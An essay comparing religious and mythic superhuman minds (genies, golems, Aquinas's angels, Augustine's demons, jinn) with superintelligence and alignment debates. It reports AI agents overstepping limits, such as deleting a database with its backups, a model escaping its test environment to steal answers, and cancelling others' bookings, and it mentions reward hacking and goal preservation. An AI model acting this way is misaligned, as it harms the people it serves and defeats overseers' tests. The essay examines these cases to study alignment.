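# Gods, Golems and Genies: How Old Ideas of Superhuman Minds Shape Expectations of Advanced AI

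## What is a superhuman mind, and why compare AI with old stories?

A superhuman mind is any imagined being that knows more or reasons better than any human. Gods, angels, demons and jinn are the oldest examples. Later writers added minds that evolve or that people manufacture, and since the mid-twentieth century some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have expected engineers to build one. Journalists, scholars and people in the AI industry now often compare AI with the older beings, and they use the comparison to argue for opposite conclusions.

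In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that AI agents (programs that act for a person, with real accounts and credentials) are genies because they grant a wish as worded and the wisher regrets it. The essay, subtitled "Old stories told us how this goes," opens with three incidents. In April 2026, an agent on a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its isolated environment and into another company to steal the answers. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The essay then turns to King Midas, the golem of Prague and the sorcerer's apprentice.

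Even an exact likeness between genies and AI agents would not show that the stories influenced the engineers who built the agents, or that they are a good guide to what agents will do next year. Raghavan and Schneier grant that there are no actual genies, so the people who told these stories were not describing real ones. Seven months earlier, Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compared warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world, and concluded that the warnings should matter less to policymakers. Since one likeness is used as a reason for concern and the other as a reason for calm, likeness alone can't support both conclusions, and it probably doesn't support either.

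### The terms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including science, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, so a computer or a mass of cultured brain tissue could qualify. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A god would presumably meet the definition, but "superintelligence" now nearly always means an AI.

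Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could exceed ours. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* explain the idea with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so that the outside world seems very slow to it.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. The bar is high. In Bostrom's definition, which Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, reproduce, the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains, so today's firms still fall short.
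- A *quality* superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster at anything.

Speed and quality of thought differ more than they seem to. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, plainly doubted it, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about speed. Bostrom answers that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. That is easier to believe of a fast engineer, who could spend the extra time designing a better mind, than of a fast dog. The difference matters for the old stories too, because people with enough time could follow the reasoning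 of a merely fast mind, but not that of a god whose reasons lie beyond human grasp.

An *intelligence explosion* is a conjectured process in which machines that design better machines quickly surpass human ability. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The *singularity*, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which such progress makes the future unpredictable to people, "a point where our models must be discarded". Thelot instead applies the word to the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and Torres (2026), in *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, to the moment when AI begins to improve itself. John von Neumann had already spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought this left out the essential element, superhuman minds, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches.

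*Alignment* means making an AI system act on the aims and values its makers intend. It is harder than it sounds because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* that a friend who goes to get you coffee won't bring back a sack of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, even though you never told them not to.

The remaining terms come from the study of religion. *Eschatology* is doctrine about the final destiny of people and the world. *Apocalypticism* is the narrower belief that a corrupt world will soon end and a transformed one will take its place. The Greek word behind it means revelation, and the sense of general catastrophe came later. Some scholars define apocalypticism much more broadly. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, uses a working definition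 that covers belief in the *possible* destruction of the world or a physical global catastrophe. It includes secular cases, especially those that draw on religious themes. Under this definition, a person who merely thinks that a nuclear war could happen comes close to qualifying, so showing that somebody's view of AI is apocalyptic establishes little about it. *Secularisation* is the movement of religious ideas into non-religious use. In arguments about AI, the *secularisation thesis* is the claim that expectations of superintelligence are religious expectations expressed in non-religious language.

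### Gods, servants and wish-granters

The old material falls into three rough groups, and writers on AI reach for each of them to illustrate a different worry.

Gods, angels and demons stand above people. Torres reports that Elon Musk describes artificial superintelligence as "basically a digital god", and some people use the phrase "God-like AI". The worry is that people could neither predict nor overrule such a mind, so everything would depend on whether it meant well. Demons are superhuman minds that don't mean well. In Thelot's reading, the superintelligence described in warnings about AI often fills the role of the Antichrist: it is persuasive and seems benevolent, but pursues its own goals.

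Other superhuman beings are the work of a maker. *7 Early Imaginings of Artificial Intelligence* (Roos, 2023) recounts that in the *Iliad*, the lame smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence, voices and skills they learned from the gods. Some five centuries later, Apollonius of Rhodes wrote of Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete by hurling boulders at ships. Later examples include the clay golem of Jewish legend, Frankenstein's creature and the robots of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose name comes from a word for forced labour and who rise up and kill the humans. The modern worry is loss of control, in which the servant turns on the master. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of AI in literature, told Roos that the "robot uprising" theme and the word "robot" both come from Čapek's play. The Greek passages contain little of that theme, since the golden attendants help Hephaestus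 and Talos guards Crete.

Other stories are about powers that grant wishes. Dionysus gives Midas the golden touch, and Midas's bread, wine and daughter turn to gold. Tithonus's lover obtains immortality for him but forgets to ask for youth. The genie must obey and doesn't care whether the wish was wise. These stories illustrate the alignment problem in its simplest form, in which an instruction fails to capture what the person wanted, without any malice or revolt. Brundage (2015) makes the same comparison in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, saying that a superintelligence, like a genie in a bottle, would by default do what people asked for, even if they later wished they had asked for something else.

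The choice of story affects what a reader prepares for. Berens, in *AIs are genies*, wants us to compare AI with genies instead of the monsters of the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, machines whose interests conflict with ours. Someone who fears a rebellious machine will look for better restraints, but with a servant that takes requests literally, choosing the request carefully may help more.

The groups overlap. Raghavan and Schneier count the golem as a type of genie, although humans made it. Vinge covered all three groups in a few lines, imagining a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, a creature that satisfies every safe wish, and a universe full of "benevolent gods". Not all these beings have superhuman *minds*. Talos is enormous, but nothing in the story makes him clever. Frankenstein's creature is a stronger candidate. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) ranks it as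 the first modern superintelligence, though it may not meet Bostrom's requirement of beating the best human brains in nearly every field. When a writer likens a superintelligence to a golem, then, the comparison is usually about power and obedience, and may not involve intelligence.

### Resemblance, influence and evidence

Three claims often appear together in this literature. The *resemblance* claim is that the old and new ideas are alike. The *influence* claim is that the old ideas helped cause the new ones. The *evidence* claim is that the likeness is evidence about whether the new ideas are true.

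Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that popular books on robotics and AI resemble early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in their sense of alienation in this world, their longing for a heavenly new one, and their hope of a transformed body in which to live there. Readers can check such a claim by comparing the texts, but resemblances are easy to find when the pattern is loose. Thelot finds six stages in end-times stories, from a soiled world through prophecy, tribulation and mortal danger to rescue and utopia, and finds the same stages in AI warnings. But Thelot's own illustrations include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out at the last second how to divert it. A real asteroid warning would fit much of this scheme and could still be correct.

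To show that a story influenced AI, we need evidence that someone encountered it and then did something differently. Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero, whose book *Myth-Made Machines* argues that myths shaped AI, offer an example in TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it*. The engineer Pete Bonasso has credited HAL 9000, the murderous computer of the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an inspiration for work on NASA's space AI systems. This is good evidence because it comes from an engineer in the field. Bradley also cites a 2022 study in which 69 per cent of UK astronomers said that science fiction had influenced their career decisions, but this is weaker evidence because astronomers are not AI developers. Neither example shows the influence of Greek myth. *Culture in the Code* (2026) claims that a premise found in the tales of Talos and Pandora, that made beings either serve or turn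 on their makers, persists in today's ideas about AI. It may well persist, but that could be because each generation passes it on or because each generation thinks of it afresh. Raghavan and Schneier attribute the recurrence of genie stories to the constancy of human nature, and if they are right, the similarity can be explained without influence. Scholars of ancient apocalypses are used to this difficulty, and CenSAMM's entry lists influences, overlaps and parallels separately.

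Scholars use earlier writing both to explore what might happen with AI and to question predictions about it. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls science fiction "an important dataset" about what might happen with AI. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, cites the poor record of prophetic books as a reason to doubt the leap from useful robots to godlike machines. "Dataset" seems too strong, because fiction needs trouble. Dihal remarks in the same Cambridge article that if Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics worked perfectly, there would be no story. Stories will therefore contain far more trouble than the world does, and nobody can use them to estimate how often AI will fail. Dillon also calls the stories thought experiments, which is easier to defend, because a thought experiment can reveal a possibility without showing how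 likely it is.

Showing that a story influenced someone's work or ideas doesn't show whether the work succeeds or the ideas are right. If HAL inspired Bonasso, that has no bearing on whether Bonasso's software works. H. G. Wells, a professed atheist, borrowed Jewish and Christian images of the end of the world for his own warnings, but the borrowing doesn't settle whether any of those warnings was sound. There can also be reason to doubt a prediction that no older story influenced. A long run of failed predictions of doom might count against a new one even if nobody making the new one had ever read the Book of Revelation.

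Brundage's review shows that Bostrom's argument can be separated from the genie. The argument's premises are that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. The doubts that Brundage reports, which date from 2014 and 2015, don't depend on the genie either. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation is too widely spread for a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might block further progress.

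In one case, a story's influence could affect whether it comes true. Dillon and her colleagues hold that stories about a new technology can change how people develop and regulate it. If so, a widely told story might help to bring about what it describes, or help to prevent it. Showing this would require evidence about the people who build and regulate the technology, and the story's age is not such evidence.

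### Who argues about this

Three groups do most of the arguing. One is literary historians, including Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, who edited *AI Narratives*. Its sixteen chapters start with Homer and cover medieval demons, the legendary android of Albertus Magnus, and mind-uploading. In *Imagining AI*, Cave and Dihal (2023) write that Hollywood's picture of AI dominates well beyond the English-speaking West, although other cultures have long had their own, very different visions of intelligent machines.

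Geraci, a scholar of religion, followed the 2008 article with a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, that draws on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers. Philosophers and AI researchers such as Bostrom and Brundage argue mostly about the prediction itself and use a genie when they want an illustration.

Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI and has worked alongside the literary historians at Cambridge, makes one of the bolder claims about how stories influence AI. She says that young white men write most AI stories for other young white men, and that this directly affects AI researchers and their research. The Cambridge project set out to study what AI researchers read and whether it influences their work at all.

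## What could gods, angels and demons know that people could not?

Writers on angels and demons tried to explain how these beings think, which the stories of Talos and the golem don't do. They asked how a mind superior to ours gets its knowledge, how fast it works and what it still can't find out. Some of their answers are precise enough to compare with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

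### Augustine's demons

In 391 or 392, riots in Alexandria ended with the destruction of the temple of the god Serapis. A pagan oracle had apparently foretold it. Augustine wrote *On the Divination of Demons* for Christian laymen who wanted to know how a false god could have predicted this correctly. Scholars usually date the short treatise, which Mattias Gassman translated in 2020, to about 406–410.

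Augustine argues that the pagan gods were demons, and that demons foresee things by natural means. Their bodies are made of air, which gives them sharper senses than ours and makes them faster than any bird. They also live far longer than people and so have seen more. Many of their apparent predictions describe distant events that have already happened, which a demon can perceive and report before any messenger arrives. Gassman compares this to having a radio when everyone else depends on horses and sails.

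Demons also make real forecasts. Sometimes they announce what they are about to do, such as spoiling the air to spread a sickness. They also read natural signs, and see a storm coming in the air much as a doctor sees an illness coming in a patient. They read strong feelings in people's faces, and Augustine thought that calmer thoughts might leave fainter marks on the body, visible to a demon but not to us. He later decided that this was too confident. O'Neill (2011), in *'You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive'*, quotes him as saying that demons do learn people's thoughts, but that people can hardly discover whether they do it through bodily signs or through some spiritual power.

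Even so, demons are often wrong. An order from above can upset their plans. Angels can change natural causes at the last moment, and the demon is then like a doctor who rightly expected a patient to recover until something from outside killed him. Demons also lie because they enjoy misleading people, and they let their interpreters take the blame. With so many explanations for failure, the theory could fit almost any record of predictions, and it is hard to see how anybody could have tested it. In the case of Serapis, the demon hardly needed foresight, because the Hebrew prophets had announced the end of the pagan gods long before. Augustine supposes that the demon kept quiet until the destruction was close, then spoke up to avoid looking ignorant.

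O'Neill concludes that demons' knowledge and power differ from ours in degree, not in kind. The article's title comes from Sherlock Holmes, who astonishes Watson by knowing where he has been, until he explains that he could tell from Watson's tanned face and stiff arm. The historian G. R. Evans had argued that Augustine's demons produce only illusions, but O'Neill replies that they really do move and change things, within the laws of nature. Augustine compares their feats to a temple where hidden magnets hold an iron image in mid-air. The image really does hang there, and only someone who doesn't know about the magnets thinks a god is responsible.

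Augustine argued that none of this makes demons worth worshipping. He compared them to a hound, which finds a hidden animal because it has a better nose, though nobody thinks it is more intelligent than the hunter. The comparison implies that a demon can know far more than a person without reasoning any better.

### Aquinas's angels

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas went much further. Questions 54 to 58 of his *Summa Theologiae* deal with what angels know and how they know it, and his reasoning starts from what angels lack.

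Aquinas held that angels have no bodies. In question 54, *Of the Knowledge of the Angels*, he infers that they have no senses or imagination, since both need bodily organs, and so have only intellect and will. He knew Augustine had written of angels and demons with bodies, but thought Augustine was using other people's opinion without endorsing it. O'Neill thinks Augustine meant it literally.

Angels have no senses, so they can't learn about lions by looking at them. In question 55, *Of the Medium of the Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas argues that God gives every angel its ideas when he creates it, whereas people acquire theirs gradually from experience. The technical term for these ideas is *intelligible species*, the forms through which a mind understands things. Angels' ideas also cover individuals. An astronomer who calculates that an eclipse is due still needs eyes to know that it is happening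 now, but an angel knows both the general truth and the particular event by intellect alone. Aquinas reasons that an angel couldn't guard a particular person without knowing that person.

In question 58, *Of the Mode of Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas claims that angels know things without reasoning. People reason by moving from one known thing to another, but an angel sees all the consequences of a principle as soon as it sees the principle. It knows what a syllogism is but never learns anything by using one. It doesn't form judgements piece by piece either. When it grasps what a lion is, it grasps everything that is true or false of lions by nature. Aquinas thinks people have to reason because our "intellectual light" is weak, whereas many people would call reasoning the height of intelligence.

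Angels also differ among themselves in how many ideas they need. God knows everything through one thing, the divine essence. The highest angels need only a few very general ideas, and the lower ones need more. Aquinas compares pupils who must have every detail explained with cleverer ones who grasp a great deal from a little. He argues that a higher angel can know each separate thing in full through one broad idea. This is his reply to the objection that general knowledge is poor knowledge, since someone who knows only that a thing is an animal knows very little about it. The angel is roughly like a physicist who explains both the tides and the orbits of the planets with a single law of gravity, except that the angel doesn't have to work anything out.

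Having fewer ideas is an advantage because an angel's attention is limited. Apart from what it sees in God, an angel can understand together only the things that fall under one idea. For anything else it has to move from idea to idea, so even an angel's thinking has a kind of sequence. An angel also does not always have in mind everything it naturally knows.

Aquinas is just as definite about the limits of angels' knowledge, one of which is the future. Anyone can know a future event through its causes, and angels understand causes better than we do. They are certain of events that must follow, such as tomorrow's sunrise. When causes usually but not always produce an effect, angels make very good conjectures, as an excellent doctor does. They can't foresee chance events at all. Only God sees the future in itself, because God's eternity takes in all of time at once. In *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*,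 the Dominican theologian Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange adds that an angel can deceive itself, especially when forecasting what people will freely choose.

Joseph Rickaby raised a difficulty in a note to *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of another of Aquinas's works. If an angel's ideas come straight from God and not from the things themselves, the angel should know future things as well as present ones. Aquinas had anticipated this, and answered that a future thing doesn't yet have a nature for the idea to resemble. The answer is not very satisfying, because it means that an angel's knowledge changes as the world changes, although the angel takes nothing in from the world. The Franciscan philosopher John Duns Scotus rejected Aquinas's view of how angels get their ideas, and Rickaby called the question very open.

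Aquinas also argues that angels and demons can't read private thoughts. He cites Augustine's treatise and agrees that they can infer a good deal from a person's face or pulse, as doctors do. But what a person is thinking about depends on that person's will, and only God has access to the will. Angels can't read one another's thoughts for the same reason, and they don't know what God freely intends unless God tells them.

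For Aquinas, an angel can't be wrong about what a natural thing is, but it could go wrong by assuming that only natural causes determine what happens. Good angels avoid this mistake by allowing for God's intervention, but demons, which are angels that rebelled, do not. Even with complete knowledge of corpses, a demon may wrongly conclude that a dead man will stay dead when God means to raise him.

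### Jinn and the Buddha

The Qur'an describes jinn as creatures that God made from fire, and they got some of their knowledge by eavesdropping on heaven. In verses 72:8–9, a group of jinn recall that they used to sit in heaven to listen, but now it is full of guards, and any jinn who tries to listen is met with a flame. In the next verse, they admit that they can't tell whether harm or good is in store for the people on earth.

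Elsewhere in the Quran, jinn work for King Solomon, making whatever he wants, including basins as big as reservoirs. In verse 34:14 Solomon dies, but the jinn don't notice and keep working until a small creature eats through the staff holding him up and his body falls. According to the verse, they would not have stayed at their humiliating labour if they had known the unseen. These jinn miss their own master's death, whereas Augustine's demons can detect even a calm thought from signs in a person's body. The jinn are still fast and strong. In 27:39 one of them offers to bring Solomon the Queen of Sheba's throne before he can rise from his place.

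Early Buddhist texts treat omniscience cautiously. In the *Tevijjavacchagotta Sutta*, a discourse in the Pali canon, a wanderer asks whether the Buddha claims to know and see everything continuously, even while asleep. The Buddha says that people who report this misrepresent him. He claims instead that he can recall his past lives and see beings die and be reborn whenever he wishes, and that he has freed himself from the mental defilements. In another discourse, the *Kannakatthala Sutta*, he says that nobody knows everything at once.

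*The Questions of King Milinda*, a later dialogue between a king and the monk Nagasena, turns this into a theory. Nagasena says the Buddha was omniscient in that he knew whatever he turned his attention to. The king objects that a mind that has to look for an answer doesn't know everything. Nagasena replies that a rich man is still rich if a guest arrives when no meal is ready. Aquinas applies much the same distinction, between having knowledge and attending to it, to what angels naturally know. Some later Buddhist schools made larger claims about the Buddha's knowledge.

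### Comparison with superintelligence

| Mind | Source of knowledge | Speed | Limits | Power to act | Nearest form of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| God, in Aquinas | God's own essence, as the cause of everything | Sees all of time at once | None | Creates everything | Quality, without limit |
| Angels, in Aquinas | Ideas that God gives them at creation | No steps of reasoning, but one idea at a time | Chance events, future free choices, private thoughts, God's intentions | Guard people and serve God | Quality |
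| Demons, in Augustine | Keen senses, long experience, natural signs | Faster than birds | Orders from above, hidden causes | Real physical effects, within natural law | Speed, in senses and movement |
| Jinn, in the Qur'an | Partly eavesdropping, until guards stop it | Can fetch a throne before a king stands up | The unseen, including Solomon's death | Building and heavy labour | None |
| The Buddha, in early texts | Direct vision that he gained by his own effort | Knows what he attends to | Not everything at once | Teaches, but others must free themselves | Quality, in part |

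Even the closest match, between Augustine's demons and Bostrom's speed superintelligence, is loose. Bostrom's superintelligence thinks faster than we do, whereas Augustine's demons perceive and travel faster, and he doesn't suggest that they think quickly. They would be closer to a person of ordinary intelligence with excellent instruments and several thousand years of experience.

Aquinas's angels match Bostrom's quality superintelligence much better, because people couldn't do what the angels do, however fast they thought. A quality superintelligence might still reason step by step and take better steps than people do, whereas Aquinas describes angels as understanding without reasoning in steps.

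None of these beings is a collective superintelligence. God reveals things to higher angels, who teach some of them to lower angels, but angels don't need to pool their natural knowledge because each already has its full share. For the same reason, an angel can't make itself cleverer, and nothing in Augustine or Aquinas corresponds to an intelligence explosion.

### Are angels a useful model for AI?

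In a paper for the twentieth World Congress of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Kainz argued that angels are, up to a point, like computers that keep data in fast memory to avoid waiting for a slow disk. An angel has no matter to slow it down, so its thinking looks instantaneous to us. Kainz noted that the comparison would be even closer if Scotus was right that angels have a kind of "incorporeal" matter and must reason in some fashion. A similar article from Catholic Exchange makes the comparison in the other direction, suggesting that computer technology almost seems to shed light on Aquinas's speculations.

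Chua (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, uses Aquinas to reject this. A computer reaches its results step by step, whereas an angel sees them at a glance. Making the computer faster never gives it an angel's way of knowing. The argument from Scotus also fails for Aquinas, who held that a mind can understand a form only by separating it from matter, so a purely intellectual being must be free of matter altogether. Chua recommends that people who want to think more like angels look to the gifts of the Holy Spirit instead of computer chips.

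This seems right as an account of what Aquinas would say about computers, but it is less relevant to superintelligence. Chua grants that implants might one day let people think vastly faster, and a machine that was "better, faster, but ultimately sequential" could still meet Bostrom's definition. The word "sequential" also describes computers less well than it did in 2001. A modern neural network does many calculations at once, though a language model still produces its text one piece after another. And Chua quotes Aquinas as saying that people, who mostly reason step by step, grasp a few first principles immediately. If one mind can know things in both ways, working in sequence can't be what rules out intuition. Chua and a computer scientist differ over the premise about matter.

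The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan has taught an undergraduate seminar on angels and demons. In *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan (2024) admits to being sceptical about AI and worries that this scepticism might be mere prejudice in favour of creatures like us. Angels help to test this because they have no bodies or brains, so a theory of intelligence that covers them can't be biased towards animals. If AI fails by the standard of that theory, the reason isn't what it is made of.

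In Jagannathan's reading of Aquinas, a mind needs both an intellect that grasps the natures of things and a will that sets its own purposes. A language model has neither, though it superficially resembles an angel. It produces a finished answer almost at once, and Aquinas held that angels only simulate the sounds of speech when they appear to talk to people. But the model recombines what people have written, and its output is no more its own speech than an echo in a cave is the speech of rocks. Jagannathan also denies that the model does any truly discursive reasoning, whereas Chua holds that working through steps is all that a computer does.

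The weak point is Jagannathan's claim, made with little argument, that language models don't aim to grasp the world. Anyone who thinks understanding is the right kind of information processing will reject that standard. The point about purposes is harder to dismiss, but it is less clear than it was in 2024. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to steal the answers was pursuing an end by means nobody had suggested. Jagannathan could reply that the end still came from the people who set the test.

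A second essay, Jagannathan's *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), is about what AI does to people rather than what it is. According to Aquinas, a demon can influence us by arranging matter into a false appearance that everybody sees, or by working on one person's imagination. A person who acts on such a vision makes a choice, but bases it on something false that another agent put there. Jagannathan sees a similar loss of control where phones, social media and AI-generated text come between people and the world. The comparison requires only that people be easy to mislead, not that AI be intelligent, let alone superintelligent, so it still stands even if everything in the first essay is wrong.

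*From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (Haselager 2024), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, adds AI to the great chain of being, the old ranking of everything from minerals up to God. Medieval thinkers learned about people by comparing them with animals and angels, and Haselager thinks the differences taught them more than the likenesses. In Aquinas, angels know the truth without reasoning, while people have to reason their way to it. Haselager thinks AI imitates the steps of reasoning but understands nothing. Haselager rates it high on "smartness", the ability to solve problems, and zero on understanding and feeling, and calls these two dimensions orthogonal, borrowing a word that Bostrom uses for the independence of intelligence and *goals*.

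Haselager's evidence consists mostly of mistakes made by AI systems. When he told the chatbot Kuki that he was losing control over his fingers, it suggested looking for them on a hand. When the language model GPT-3 was asked to complete a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, it had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Kuki is weak evidence about large language models, because it ran mainly on hand-written rules. The GPT-3 example is from 2020, and Haselager expected such mistakes to become rarer. He argues that even rare mistakes reveal that the systems work by form and frequency, without meaning. But if a few bad answers are evidence that a system doesn't understand, then good answers to the same kind of question should be some evidence that it does, and Haselager gives them no weight.

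As a materialist, Haselager thinks it reasonable to expect that scientists will eventually explain understanding and build it into a machine. But for Chua, even that machine would be on the wrong side of the gap, because it would still be made of matter.

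## Was a greater mind expected to be good, and could it be trusted?

Aquinas thought that the devil, the first angel to sin, had probably been the highest angel of all, and so the greatest mind God had created. In *Of God and His Creatures*, he reasons that an angel would settle for its own excellence, instead of looking beyond it to God, only if that excellence was very great.

### Does intellect bring goodness?

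The usual explanations of wrongdoing don't work for an angel. In question 63 of the *Summa*, *The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, Aquinas says that people who choose something evil always do so out of ignorance or error. An adulterer may know that adultery is wrong, but passion or habit makes the pleasure look good at that moment. Angels have no passions, and they couldn't have formed a bad habit before their first sin. Aquinas also denies that God could have made some of them bad, because he holds that every intellect is by nature inclined towards good in general. He concludes that the devil was good in the first instant of his existence and most likely fell in the next.

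Aquinas answers that one can also sin by wanting a good thing in the wrong way, like someone who prays but ignores the Church's rules for prayer. This requires no false belief, only a failure to consider something one ought to consider. The devil knew he could not become God's equal. He wanted perfect happiness, which is good, but wanted to reach it by his own power instead of receiving it from God. Aquinas doesn't really explain why a mind that sees all the consequences of a principle at once would overlook the consideration that mattered most.

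Anselm of Canterbury had tackled the same puzzle almost two centuries earlier, in the dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*. *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil* (Wood, 2016) separates the question of how the devil's choice could be free and truly his own from the question of how it could have seemed reasonable to him. Anselm answers the first by saying that God gives every rational creature two inclinations, one towards justice and one towards its own benefit. The two can conflict, and neither forces the will. Satan put benefit before justice because he wanted some real good that God meant to give the angels later but had forbidden for the time being. Anselm doesn't explain why Satan chose this way, except to say that he willed it.

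Wood thinks this leaves the problem of reasonableness unsolved. If someone who is offered a fortune jumps out of a twentieth-floor window instead, saying that they were free to jump doesn't explain why they did. Anselm partly saw this, because he argued that the angels knew they would deserve punishment but could not know that God would inflict it. Wood models the story with indifference curves, which economists use to show how much of one good a buyer would give up for another. In this model, if God gave the angels a strong preference for obedience, their fall is very hard to understand, but if God made them almost ready to fall, God seems responsible for it.

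John Duns Scotus adopted Anselm's two inclinations, towards benefit and towards justice. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command*, Scotus held that Lucifer began by loving union with God, which is good, but came to love it too much as an advantage to himself. Scotus also borrowed Anselm's idea of an angel inclined towards benefit but not justice. He thought such an angel would pursue its own advantage as hard as it could, but would not be sinning, because it could not hold back.

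The modern counterpart is the premise that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues for the idea by imagining an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake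 could reason in the same way.

Aquinas and Bostrom agree that a mind can know a great deal and still not be good. Aquinas notes that the name "cherubim" refers to knowledge and "seraphim" to burning love, and that demons can bear only the first name, because mortal sin is compatible with knowledge but not with the love of God. In a 2024 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that even if there are objective moral truths and AIs discover them, the AIs might rebel anyway, "like the demons did". Aquinas and Bostrom also both give reasons to expect a bad goal to last. Aquinas held that an angel's will is inflexible once it has chosen. Bostrom argues that an agent will usually protect its present final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them.

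But Aquinas would have rejected the thesis. He thought that an angel that by nature wanted only paperclips could not exist, because every intellect starts out inclined towards the good. He also inferred that most angels stayed loyal, since sin goes against their nature and what is against nature happens less often. *Playing God* (Redding, 2024) argues that classical Christianity holds that true intelligence naturally aligns with goodness. This is true of Aquinas's angels as they were created, but the devil was one of them and still turned to evil.

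The comparison also fails over who is to blame. Anselm and Aquinas had to explain the fall without finding any fault in the maker, whereas an AI's bad goals are ordinarily explained by a fault in how it was made. Such an AI may simply pursue the goals its training gave it, without rebelling against anything. That would make it more like Scotus's angel with one inclination than like the devil.

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be good. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that a mind better than ours at every other kind of reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and should see that a goal like making paperclips is not worthwhile. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a mind with that goal might see this and not care. Changing the goal would mean fewer paperclips, so the mind would have no motive to change it.

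Olle Häggström described a different route to a moral superintelligence. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. Then it seems that a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards the link between judgement and motivation. But Dung does not find the link comforting, because it only concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, philosophers who believe in the link will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

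Peter Railton's objection is harder to answer. He suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that systems which become very intelligent would normally become moral too. Dung's paperclip example doesn't answer this, because the machine in it already has its goal, and Railton is asking how machines get their goals. Dung has better evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a score. Engineers can train systems to do very well on almost any score, and some game-playing systems have circled to collect points instead of playing the game. Dung admits it is an open question whether a system could learn the whole range of real-world abilities from just any score. The orthogonality thesis therefore looks sound as a claim about which minds are possible, which is how Bostrom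 meant it, but we can't infer from it which minds training will usually produce.

### Checking a superior's word

If a superior mind can be bad, people who deal with one need a way to tell whether it is. Deuteronomy 18 gives a simple test, which is that a prophet whose prediction fails did not speak for God. Deuteronomy 13 gives a test for the harder case of a prophet whose sign comes true. If he urges people to worship other gods, they must not listen, because a correct prediction doesn't prove good intentions. Augustine's demons, who often predict correctly and enjoy misleading people, would pass the first test and fail the second.

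Christians came to call this kind of testing the *discernment of spirits*. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, set out rules for it in his *Spiritual Exercises* of 1548. He warned that an evil spirit can pose as an angel of light, starting with holy thoughts that suit a devout person and then gradually leading that person astray. He therefore told people to examine the whole course of their thoughts. If it ended in something bad, or in something less good than they had intended, they should suspect the spirit and retrace the steps to learn how it had misled them. Aquinas gives a reason to expect such imitation in *On the Wickedness of Demons*, where he says that demons arrogantly copy God by assigning agents to attack people, much as God assigns angels to help them.

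These rules work only for someone who can already tell good from bad, so a spirit that gradually changed a person's judgement could defeat them. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* raises a similar worry about chatbots: people tend to trust something that seems to know them and comforts them, and demons offer signs that people find meaningful because of what they already want to see. This is a good reason to be careful with a welcome answer, although it can also be true.

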